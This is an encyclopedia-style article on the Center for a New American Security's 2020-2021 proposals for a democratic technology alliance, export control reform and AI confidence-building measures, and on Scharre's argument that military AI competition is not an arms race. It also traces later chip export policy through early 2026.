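# The Center for a New American Security on AI, technology alliances and arms control, 2020 to 2021

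## CNAS and the American debate on AI in 2020

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works on American defense and foreign policy. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at its Technology and National Security Program put forward four ideas about artificial intelligence and the rivalry with China. They wanted the technologically advanced democracies to form a standing alliance on technology policy. They wanted the United States to use export controls (rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a license for them) more sparingly and together with allies. They argued that military competition in AI is dangerous but not an arms race. They also listed possible confidence-building measures, steps such as hotlines and advance notice that make accidental war less likely.

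Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. CNAS describes itself as independent and bipartisan, does no lobbying and takes no institutional positions, so each proposal represents only the views of the people who signed it. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 45 to 50 full-time employees and a budget of $13.6 million in fiscal year 2023. CNAS is small for its reach, much of which comes from people who move between CNAS and the government. Robert Work, for example, ran CNAS in 2013 and 2014, became deputy secretary of defense, and later returned to CNAS.

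The technology program turned toward AI in July 2017, when CNAS made Paul Scharre its director. Urwitz (2017), in *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program*, listed AI, autonomy and other emerging technologies as the program's subjects and promised to bring policymakers and technologists together. Much of that collaboration took place in a task force on AI and national security, which CNAS ran from 2018 to 2023. Work and Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, co-chaired it (CNAS, 2018). The members were academics, former officials and executives from companies such as Cisco and BAE Systems. In August 2021 CNAS added staff from Google and OpenAI to the task force, whose members also came from Lockheed Martin and Leidos (CNAS, 2021).

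### The authors and their work

Scharre served in the Army Rangers as an infantryman, sniper and reconnaissance team leader, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. Later, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) adapts parts of his 2020 doctoral thesis at King's College London, on autonomous weapons and stability. His career shows in the paper's argument, which draws much of its evidence from how the Pentagon tests and buys equipment.

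Michael Horowitz, an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and wrote *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He too had worked in the Pentagon, in its policy office. Scharre cites a 2018 article by Horowitz for the idea that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile, and much of their shared thinking is based on this comparison. They co-wrote *AI and International Stability* (2021), the paper on confidence-building measures.

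Martijn Rasser had been a senior intelligence officer and analyst at the CIA, then chief of staff at Muddy Waters Capital, an investment research firm, and director of analysis at Kyndi, an AI startup. His writing on technology policy accordingly pays close attention to supply chains and to how countries acquire foreign know-how. He wrote *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) alone, but wrote the alliance proposal, *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020), with colleagues at CNAS and two partners, the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and the Asia-Pacific Initiative in Tokyo. They invited nearly 700 officials, executives and scholars from 16 countries to contribute. By August 2021 Rasser was directing the technology program, and Scharre had become CNAS's vice president and director of studies.

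The main AI and technology output of these authors and their colleagues in the two years was as follows:

- January 2020: *Rising to the China Challenge*, a strategy for competing with China in the Indo-Pacific, by a large CNAS team that included Scharre and Rasser.
- August 2020: *To Protect America's Edge, Focus on Tech Indigenization*, Rasser's argument for aiming export controls at a rival's efforts to replace foreign technology with its own.
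- October 2020: *Common Code*, the plan for a technology alliance.
- December 2020: *Rethinking Export Controls*, Rasser's case for reform.
- December 2020: a CNAS report on digital freedom (2020), with a call for a federal data protection framework.
- January 2021: *AI and International Stability*, the menu of confidence-building measures.
- June 2021: *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre's article in the *Texas National Security Review*.
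- September 2021: a CNAS commentary (2021) on techno-democracies, meaning democracies with advanced technology industries, for the journal *Le Grand Continent*.

### Washington in 2020

The Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei was the test case for American technology policy in these years. In May 2019 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a license, and in 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. Rasser recounts that the American chipmaker Micron complained of getting no decision on its license applications for China, while several of its American competitors concluded that the rules did not cover their products and kept selling. Huawei began building phones without American chips. The controls kept widening. The CNAS commentary *Export Controls Are Bigger and Broader* (2020) noted that new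 rules in June 2020 broadened the definition of which companies belong to the Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan militaries.

The pandemic added a fear of dependence on foreign chips to the debate. Carmakers that had cut their chip orders in the spring of 2020 could not restore them when demand returned, and one American manufacturer lost an estimated $2.5 billion, according to Eric Schmidt and Robert Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. Schmidt and Work were more alarmed that a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips.

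Military AI was already in use on a modest scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) listed research on intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations and command and control, and noted that American forces had used AI in Iraq.

Joe Biden's election in November 2020 gave these arguments a new audience. In his export control paper, published five weeks after the vote, Rasser faulted the Trump administration for using controls as a "haphazard and blunt tool". Others outside CNAS also pressed for alliances. In *Democratic Source Code for a New U.S.-EU Tech Alliance*, Schaake and Barker (2020) urged the incoming administration to build one with the European Union.

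Schmidt and Work wrote their letter as heads of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the official body at the center of the debate. Congress created it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members. NSCAI's *Preface* describes a broad remit, from national competitiveness and research funding to the risks and ethics of military use. The commission issued interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and special papers on the pandemic. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) reported that the commission submitted its final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Work summarized its message as "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They asked for perhaps $35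 billion to revive American chipmaking and $40 billion for federal AI research.

The commission and CNAS shared many people. Among the commissioners listed in NSCAI's *Final Report*, Work and Moore had co-chaired the CNAS task force, José-Marie Griffiths joined it in 2021, and Jason Matheny commented on the draft of *Common Code*. NSCAI's *Staff List* thanks Scharre and Horowitz as outside contributors, along with Elsa Kania and Brendan McCord of the task force's research team. Because of this overlap, agreement between the commission and CNAS authors does not amount to two independent judgments. Scharre, for example, had contributed to the commission's report, which he held up in 2021 as a model of how to compete in AI while admitting the risks.

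### How American export controls work

Export controls work mainly through licenses. The government lists certain items, destinations and buyers, and a company must apply for permission before making a listed sale. Officials can grant the application, refuse it or leave it pending. From 6 January 2020, American companies needed a special license to sell certain AI software for satellite imagery abroad (Bown 2020).

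The traditional aim of trade controls is to keep technology with military applications away from adversaries, according to *Trade Controls Are a Limited Tool of Foreign Policy* (2020), a commentary that CNAS and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) both published. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to weapons and other military goods and cover knowledge as well as hardware. Rasser gives the example of an American university researcher who knows controlled technical data and cannot work with foreign colleagues on a defense project without a license or an exemption. Presenting unpublished research at a conference can also require approval if foreigners may attend.

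Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, come under separate rules at the Commerce Department. Most AI chips and software fall under these rules, and the judgment is harder because a hospital and an air force can use the same chip.

US export controls also apply to some foreign products that contain American parts. Under the *de minimis* rule, a product made abroad is exempt from some of these controls if controlled American content makes up no more than a set share of its fair market value, typically 25 percent. A foreign machine worth $1 million that contains $300,000 of controlled American components has a share of 30 percent, so the controls apply. The maker can avoid them by replacing $60,000 of those components with Japanese ones, which lowers the share to 24 percent. It can also keep every American part and raise the stated cost of its foreign labor and materials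 from $700,000 to $950,000. The machine is then worth $1.25 million on paper, and the share is again 24 percent. Rasser warns of both responses. The first reduces American suppliers' sales, and the second gets around the rule without changing the machine.

If only one country controls an export, buyers can go elsewhere. Governments set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, as a successor to Cold War regimes, to prevent this. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that its members agree by consensus on common lists of dual-use items, so that their companies face the same restrictions. Each government still makes its own licensing decisions. Consensus makes the lists slow to change, and Russia is a member, which limits what the arrangement can do about a contest between great powers.

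### Arms control and confidence-building measures

Export controls are meant to keep a capability from a rival, while arms control and confidence-building measures both require the rival's cooperation, or at least its parallel restraint. Horowitz and Scharre define arms control as agreements in which states forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. Confidence-building measures are actions that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended war, and they do not require states to give up any weapons.

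The standard examples of confidence-building measures come from the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow accepted that war was possible but wanted to avoid one caused by a misunderstanding. In June 1963 they agreed on a hotline between their leaders. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment between their navies and provided for regular consultation. Neither measure reduced the number of missiles or ships. The limits on strategic missile defense that the two powers negotiated in the same era, by contrast, were arms control proper. The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe gave confidence-building measures formal standing at Helsinki in 1975.

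Horowitz and Scharre follow the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in dividing these measures into four categories: sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting readiness and operations. The last category comes close to arms control, so these measures and arms control are less distinct than the definitions suggest. A workable test is whether a state gives up a weapon or a use of it, or only accepts rules about how its forces behave.

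Such rules can limit violence even when they fail to prevent it. Indian and Chinese troops clashed in the Himalayas in 2020 despite agreements on border measures in 1996 and 2005. But both sides generally kept to the agreed restraint on firearms, which Horowitz and Scharre think probably reduced the number of deaths.

### Who paid for the work

Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funded the project that proposed a technology alliance. Eric Schmidt also chaired the national commission on AI. CNAS acknowledges the grant on the project's page, and its German partner, MERICS, acknowledges it in *Addressing the China Challenge to Democratic Technology Policy*. *Rethinking Export Controls* names no funder of its own.

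Two other foundations funded the military AI work. In September 2018, Carnegie Corporation of New York made a 24-month grant for interdisciplinary work on AI's role in international security, according to its grant page, *For a project on artificial intelligence and international security*. The money helped pay for workshops in Washington, Oxford and Stanford and for the paper on confidence-building measures. Scharre's arms race article credits both Carnegie and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a funder with a program on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy recommended $116,744 for Scharre's work in October 2020, according to its *AI and Security Projects*. Its *Risks from Militarized AI* records a further $101,187 for a working group on confidence-building measures, made up of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts. Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the October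 2020 grant for Open Philanthropy, is among the reviewers Horowitz and Scharre thank in their paper.

These sums were small compared with later grants. Good Ventures' *Work on AI Governance* records an Open Philanthropy grant to CNAS of $5.1 million in July 2022, and Good Ventures lists a follow-up of $8.3 million, each over three years. Together they equal roughly one year of CNAS's budget. They cannot have influenced papers from 2020 and 2021, but they are relevant to how one reads CNAS's later work on AI.

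CNAS has a policy on intellectual independence to limit donor influence. It keeps sole editorial control, states that condition in the acceptance letter for any gift of $250 or more, and publishes an annual list of those donors. It generally refuses anonymous gifts, with occasional exceptions for individuals. Companies can join a partnership program that invites them to events and gives them access to its experts. The policy protects what an author writes once a project exists, but it has less effect on which projects are funded. Even if no donor interfered with the writing, funding decisions could still reflect the interests of a donor such as Schmidt, who wanted the United States to win a technology competition with China.

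## A technology alliance of democracies and shared export controls

In *Common Code*, Rasser and colleagues argued that no single democracy could lead in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and telecommunications at once, or control their supply chains. Yet democracies made technology policy separately, and mostly in reaction to events. No existing body seemed suited to coordinating their policies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with 37 members, was too large and diffuse. The G7 was about the right size but lacked technology powers such as South Korea and the Netherlands, and rebuilding it around technology would take it far from its original purpose.

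### Workshops and a survey

The team worked from March to June 2020. It posted a discussion draft on Google Docs, held three online workshops timed for Washington, Tokyo and Berlin, and sent a 22-question survey to 643 people. In all, nearly 200 people took part. The team concluded that there was "a remarkable alignment" on what an alliance should do first.

The survey gives that conclusion only modest support. It was answered by 66 people, about one in ten of those invited, and 40 of them were in the United States. Nobody answered from Canada, France or South Korea, three of the ten proposed founding countries. Of the 52 people who answered a question on whether the democracies needed a new group, 37 called it urgent and 13 thought it useful but not a priority. One of the others objected that the real purpose was to decouple from China, which was "against European interests". People who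 disliked the idea also had less reason to fill in a long survey about it.

Some survey answers did not support the plan. Twenty-nine respondents saw a very high need for work on norms and standards, but only 15 said the same of protecting technology, for example through export controls. On decision-making, 20 of 48 preferred some form of majority vote, while 15 preferred consensus, the method chosen in the plan.

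### What the alliance would do

The ten founders would be Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union would join as a core member without a vote. *Common Code* left India out because informal talks with Indian officials in March 2020 suggested it would not want to be a founder. By the launch event in October, Rasser thought India might want a seat from the start, according to CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020).

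The alliance would have no treaty and only a small secretariat. Leaders and ministers would meet once a year and senior officials every quarter, while temporary working groups of officials, companies and academics would do the detailed work. Rasser estimated that a willing American president could get from the first phone calls to a first summit in about a year. The drawback of this informality is that one reluctant member could block a decision, and no treaty would bind members to carry out what they had agreed.

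The authors gave the alliance four priorities:

- Members would diversify their supply chains. They could pool money for chip factories, which cost $10 billion to $20 billion each, and so rely less on Taiwan.
- They would protect critical technologies by aligning their export controls on chipmaking equipment and sharing a database of Chinese efforts to acquire foreign know-how.
- They would coordinate development finance to give poorer countries alternatives to Chinese digital networks.
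- They would work together in standards bodies and agree on norms for the use of technology.

The plan has no chapter on AI, and its most concrete AI proposal concerns facial recognition. Members would agree on how the technology fits into existing law, what due process people should have and which uses no member should tolerate. They would then promote these norms abroad and act against violations. Chinese companies were already proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the democracies had no common position. The plan also calls for guidelines for research partnerships with nondemocratic countries, with particular attention to frontier AI. It hardly mentions military AI. One survey respondent suggested that members exchange methods for testing military AI and reviewing its legality, but this is not among the plan's recommendations.

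The proposal on chipmaking equipment was arguably the most consequential for AI. Training advanced AI takes large numbers of advanced chips, and a country that cannot buy the equipment will struggle to make them. *Common Code* said that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together accounted for 90 percent of world production of this equipment. Two months later Rasser wrote that a handful of firms in the same three countries held nearly two-thirds of the market. His figure may be lower because he counted only the leading firms. On either figure, the three governments acting together could cut off most of the supply.

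In Axios' *How democracies can push back on China's growing tech dominance*, Rasser said the project aimed to "proactively outcompete" rivals rather than spend so much energy on blocking them. Much of the plan fits that description, but the equipment controls are a way of blocking a competitor.

### The T-12 and the missing Dutch

Eight days before *Common Code* came out, CNAS posted a similar proposal by its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, and Jared Cohen, who then ran Google's technology incubator Jigsaw. *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020), published in Foreign Affairs, proposed an informal "T-12" that would begin by sharing information on supply chains, 5G risks and AI safety. Eight of its members were also on the *Common Code* list. The other four were Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. Italy, the Netherlands and the EU were only on the *Common Code* list. The T-12 list was the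 same in Le Grand Continent's *Unite technodemocracies* (2021).

Cohen and Fontaine's initial list of members has a serious omission in the Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. *Common Code* had a better list for controlling exports of chipmaking equipment. Cohen and Fontaine knew of the Dutch position, since they named Dutch firms among those whose market share China hoped to reduce. But they saw the Netherlands as a candidate for a later enlargement, to about 20 members within five years, and they also deferred joint controls on chipmaking equipment.

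Cohen and Fontaine were more explicit about dealing with rivals. They expected China and Russia to see the T-12 as a threat but thought it was worth forming anyway. They thought the group could still work with illiberal states on AI safety, within limits.

### Rasser's case against careless controls

In December 2020, Rasser noted in CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* that the American share of world spending on research and development had fallen from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2018. American spending had held at around 3 percent of GDP, so the share fell because spending grew elsewhere, above all in China. With know-how spread so widely, the United States could rarely deny a technology to anyone by acting alone.

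Total research spending is only a rough guide to that power. The Dutch share is tiny, yet no one else can supply machines equal to ASML's best. A control's effect depends on whether the buyer has another source, and Rasser's recommendations rely on that test more than on total spending.

He listed six unintended consequences of export controls:

- American companies lose sales, because licensing is slow and costly. Some small firms stop making controlled goods altogether.
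- Foreign companies design American parts out of their products. In October 2020 ASML's chief executive said the company was looking at non-American alternatives for some measuring tools.
- Foreign competitors take the business. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China ineffective, largely because European and Japanese firms kept selling machines less than two generations behind the best.
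- Research with allies suffers. In 2005 Britain seriously considered leaving the F-35 fighter program, partly over access to the plane's source code.
- The targeted country speeds up its indigenization, making for itself what it used to buy. Chinese leaders pointed to American policy on Huawei as their reason for redoubling this effort.
- Companies cannot plan their research, investments or supply chains when the rules are unclear.

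Rasser still saw a role for export controls and offered three tenets for using them. First, Washington should work with allies in most cases. Second, it should raise the threshold for controls by using them to preserve a technological edge rather than to win concessions, aiming them at a rival's efforts to develop the technology domestically, and applying them only where the rival has no other way to get it. Third, it should reframe the goal, making controls one part of a national strategy that also funds research.

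### What happened to American satellites

The satellite industry is his fullest example. American companies had about 75 percent of the world market before 1998, when new rules placed satellites under ITAR, the strict export regime for military goods. By 2012 they had less than 50 percent. European manufacturers had started offering "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no American parts under these controls, so buyers could avoid American licensing. In a Commerce Department survey of nearly 1,000 respondents, 35 percent reported losing sales because of export controls between 2009 and 2012.

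In CNAS's *For Effective Controls, Build Coalitions* (2020), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics reported a steeper fall for commercial satellites, from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. His period starts three years before the new rules, so they cannot explain the whole fall. European industry would probably have grown anyway, and companies that answer a survey about regulation have an interest in blaming it. Rasser wrote only that controls "likely" hurt the industry. His best evidence is that ITAR-free satellites often sold for more than their American equivalents, which is hard to explain unless buyers were paying to avoid the rules.

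The lesson applies only partly to chips. European firms could already build good satellites when the American rules changed, so customers could buy from them instead. A Chinese chipmaker that loses access to ASML's best machines has no other supplier for them. But it can still buy many of the tools that American companies sell from Japanese or Dutch firms, so American toolmakers could easily lose business as American satellite makers did.

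### Do controls slow indigenization or speed it up?

Rasser's second tenet is that export controls work best against a country's efforts to develop technology domestically. This is in tension with one of the consequences he listed, that controls push the country to speed up those efforts.

Banning the sale of finished chips gives China a reason to make its own but leaves it free to buy the machines for doing so. Banning the machines adds to that motive but takes away the means. This is presumably why Rasser wanted controls only at chokepoints with no way around them. He noted that China had spent decades on chips and jet engines with limited progress, but warned that the attempt itself has side benefits, such as more engineers and research, that could make China more competitive in the long run. A good chokepoint control therefore delays China, and its value depends on how the United States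 and its allies use the delay.

Rasser's first tenet makes allies essential, but his second favors the controls they may be least willing to accept, a harder problem that he did not resolve. Chorzempa argued that controls meant to hold back China's broader technological development are less likely to work because other countries are unlikely to share that goal, and that those countries are more willing to join against a specific military threat.

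### Objections to a bloc of democracies

Soon after the 2020 election, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* that one group could not both deny China advanced technology and spread democratic norms. Trying to do both, he wrote, would probably mean doing neither well. He also objected that a club of ten or twelve rich states would leave out countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, whose choices will decide how far Chinese technology spreads. *Common Code* proposed that the alliance work with outside countries on particular projects. This would let a country like Kenya take part without a vote, which only partly answers the objection.

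The question of who counts as a democracy got little attention. *Common Code* requires members to be committed to liberal values and human rights but gives no way to measure that commitment and no procedure for dealing with a member that stops qualifying. The question already mattered for two proposed members of the T-12, Israel and India. Cohen and Fontaine themselves expected Europeans to object that Israel's NSO Group sold phone spyware to autocracies. In March 2021 the monitoring group Freedom House downgraded India from "free" to "partly free".

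At the launch of *Common Code*, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, warned that "peeling off" individual EU states could weaken the Union's position. She wanted a larger coalition based on a shared democratic model of governing technology rather than on technological capacity. Rasser replied that a group including all 27 EU members might get bogged down. Feldstein sided with Schaake on this point, since most digital powers had moved from the member states to Brussels. A year later, Rasser addressed the broader fear of American dominance in *The Case for an Alliance of Techno-Democracies*, an article for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. He argued that every member would have leverage because the United States depends on its allies for chips and telecommunications equipment. That argument is convincing for the Netherlands or South Korea, but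 less so for a country without a chokepoint of its own.

Human rights groups doubted whether the United States was fit to lead. Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the framing of democracy against authoritarianism risks glossing over American abuses, and pointed out that core powers of bulk data collection took seven years to expire after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. Its earlier *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global* (2021) had called on Washington to reform its own surveillance first. *Common Code* agreed in principle that democracies should set an example at home, and its proposal on facial recognition would have applied to members too, but it did not make any domestic reform a condition of joining.

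Finally, a bloc could harden the rivalry with China. Rasser answered that the two technology systems had already begun to separate because leaders on both sides wanted it. He thought China would have less reason to build a rival system if countries with most of the world's GDP and research spending offered common standards. This is plausible for technical standards, which China could adopt, but not for export controls, which shut China out whatever standards it follows. China also became more prominent in CNAS writing on the alliance over time. The 2020 plan presented the alliance as mainly about the democracies' own competitiveness. *What Would a US-Led Global Technology Alliance Look Like?*, published in The Diplomat in 2021, listed "aligning strategic perspectives" on China first among three goals.

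### What governments did instead

Governments did not set up the alliance or the T-12, but they built several smaller arrangements, beginning with the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in June 2021. Schaake and Barker had called for a council with almost the same name seven months earlier. Through the new council, the United States dealt with the EU as a whole, as Schaake wanted. The council produced a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and a warning system for chip shortages. It held its sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024, the last under President Biden.

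The Quad, a loose grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, also worked on technology. With Australian government support, the ANU National Security College (2024) managed a series of policy papers from the four countries, with CNAS as the American partner. Rasser welcomed the Quad's work but feared that many uncoordinated coalitions would adopt conflicting rules. At their first in-person summit, in September 2021, the Quad's leaders issued principles for technology and a plan to map chip supply chains. Webster and Sherman observed in *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* that the summit statements never mentioned China, although its growing strength was plainly the reason for the group.

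In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips unless they had a license. The United States acted first and persuaded its allies afterward. Japan began to require licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, restricted some of the next-best models that September.

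Chinese chipmakers stocked up during the interval, and China's share of ASML's machine sales roughly doubled in 2023. That August, Huawei released a phone with a processor that a Chinese foundry had made on older lithography machines, with circuitry finer than the American controls were supposed to allow. Both support Rasser's advice to bring allies in from the start. The phone also bears out his warning about indigenization, though China still had no machines as good as ASML's best.

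The Dutch part of this episode counts against Feldstein and Schaake on one point. The EU keeps a common list of controlled goods, but national governments issue the licenses, and the Dutch government imposed these controls itself. The Netherlands was the EU member that mattered for chipmaking equipment, so *Common Code* was right to give it its own seat. However, an understanding among three governments was enough, and they didn't need a standing alliance to reach it.

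Allied alignment and American chip policy both became less settled in 2025. That January the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 allies and partners easy access to American AI chips and capped sales to most other countries. The 18 included all the other *Common Code* founders but not India or Israel, which were both on the T-12 list. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell China AI chips designed to meet earlier American limits, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department opened the way for such sales case by case. Both arrangements traded controls for money, although Rasser had advised against trading them for concessions.

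In December 2025, the United States started a new technology coalition called Pax Silica, based on a nonbinding declaration on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centers. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Israel. *Common Code* had also proposed a group that would start with supply chains and have no treaty. But Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, joined Pax Silica in January 2026. The United States had kept the idea of a small group with useful suppliers and investors, but dropped the requirement in both CNAS proposals that members share political values.

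## Scharre's case that military AI competition is not an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argued that militaries were spending far too little on AI for their competition to count as an arms race. He thought the competition could still make wars harder to control and lead militaries to deploy unsafe systems. By 2021, people with very different views were talking of an "AI arms race". Researchers had used the phrase in a 2015 open letter warning against autonomous weapons, and Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief buyer, wrote in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China" to urge the Pentagon to move faster.

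Scharre and others had made similar arguments in 2019, and his 2021 article added a quantitative definition of an arms race. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), Scharre argued that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, and that this was the real danger for each country, not falling behind. Two weeks later, Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, called the arms race framing inaccurate and potentially dangerous in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked what the countries were supposed to be racing toward, since machine learning is a toolbox for everything from recognizing objects to writing symphonies.

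### AI as a technology rather than a weapon

Scharre starts from Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity, as a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. He accepts that countries may be in a technology race and that the stakes are high. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but grew by only 7 percent in Russia. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. He expects the largest benefits of AI to also come indirectly, through productivity and health more than through weapons.

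AI's uses across the whole economy don't by themselves show that there is no arms race. Steel and steam engines had such uses too, and the navies of 1914 built battleships with them. Scharre agrees that militaries can put AI into weapons, so his case depends on how much they spend.

### Wallace's definition and the $5 billion

Scharre takes his definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Two or more countries must be increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defense policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, which can reach 20 to 25 percent.

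Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and capability, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020. That was about 0.7 percent of its total budget of just over $700 billion.

But Wallace's test concerns growth, and the 0.7 percent figure is AI's share of the budget. Scharre gives no growth rate for AI spending and no Chinese figure. Doubling $5 billion in a year would add only 0.7 percentage points to the growth of a $700 billion budget. For AI alone to add 10 percent, or $70 billion, spending on it would have to grow fifteenfold, to $75 billion. Even if the rest of the budget grew at Wallace's normal rate, AI spending would have to grow eight- or ninefold to bring total growth to 10 percent.

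So AI could not have been pushing the American budget into an arms race in 2020. Wallace requires abnormal growth on both sides, so the missing Chinese figure doesn't matter much here. However, the share covers only one year and doesn't show how fast AI spending was growing. If the $5 billion had doubled every year, it would have reached $80 billion by 2024.

The total budget is also a doubtful measure of an arms race. Scharre cites the Anglo-German naval race before 1914 as a classic arms race, and it was a contest in one class of weapon. Suppose a country spends a third of its military budget on its navy, and naval spending grows by 20 percent a year while the rest grows by 2 percent. The total then grows by 8 percent, which is below Wallace's threshold despite the naval race. Scharre notes that other scholars also look for rapid growth in military forces, and that some set no numerical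 threshold.

Measuring spending on one class of weapon has the opposite flaw, because a new program can grow tenfold, from $1 million to $10 million, and threaten nobody. It is also hard to decide what to count. James Lewis, in a commentary for the think tank CEPA, pointed out that earlier arms races had simple metrics, such as the number of battleships or missiles, and that AI has none. That is true of AI in general but less so of autonomous drones. A better test than Scharre's would probably be whether spending on such weapons is both large and growing abnormally fast, and whether a rival is responding in kind.

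### War at machine speed

Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, which Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. This can benefit the first state, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter, but if the rival reacts, both can end up worse off. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on it, and the result was more suffering on both sides without much advantage to either.

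Scharre's larger worry about AI is speed. Robert Work asked in 2016 what to do if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are faster, even if they are bad. A military that lets machines decide gains time, so its rival feels pressure to do the same. Eventually humans can no longer follow the fighting. Some Chinese scholars call this point a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call the result "hyperwar". Political leaders might then be unable to stop a war, because their own forces would be acting faster than they could give orders.

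Scharre's main evidence is a comparison with stock markets. Automated trading at millisecond speeds has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices swing sharply before anyone can intervene. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. No regulator can halt a war, so states would have to agree on limits themselves.

The comparison with trading shows how fast systems can interact badly, but it doesn't show that armies will hand over decisions as readily as traders did. Scharre says commanders want to keep control of their forces, which makes them less likely to delegate decisions. In a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said large-scale war at machine speed might be several decades away. So far, he said, machines control only a narrow domain, such as missile defense. Even there, the Patriot air defense system was involved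 in friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

### Cutting corners on testing

Scharre also warns of a race to the bottom on safety, in which rivals cut testing short to field AI systems first. Machine learning raises the risk because its failures are hard to predict. In 2017 the Pentagon's JASON scientific advisers called deep neural networks immature in their reliability and doubted that ordinary software checks would work on them.

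Scharre's fullest example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre also cites the F-35 fighter, which shows that a slow bureaucracy can still rush a critical step. The F-35 went into production before its first test flight, although the program took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

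Neither case involves a foreign rival, though. The V-22's program manager blamed a funding deadline. The example is good evidence that militaries skip tests when they are in a hurry, but it doesn't show that competition with another country causes the hurry. Scharre's evidence on competitive pressure comes from companies. He cites reports on self-driving cars and on Boeing's rush to beat Airbus with the 737 Max. Military rivalry could plausibly have the same effect, but he gives no direct example of it.

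### Better testing and less talk of a race

Scharre's most urgent remedy is for the Pentagon to improve its testing and evaluation of AI. In 2019 RAND researchers found the Pentagon's procedures "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". His advice holds even if the rest of his argument is wrong, because whatever its rivals do, a military benefits from having weapons that work.

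He also wants governments to send costly signals, meaning actions they would be unlikely to take unless they were sincere. Funding safety research and test facilities would be more convincing than a statement of principles. He favors openness about testing procedures and, where rivals will cooperate, confidence-building measures.

Finally, Scharre asks officials to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, because the claim may lead other states to take shortcuts. He gives no example of a program that skipped tests because of such talk. There is better evidence that fear of falling behind leads to wasteful arming. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, by Haydn Belfield and a coauthor in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draws that lesson from the history of nuclear competition.

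### The case for keeping the term

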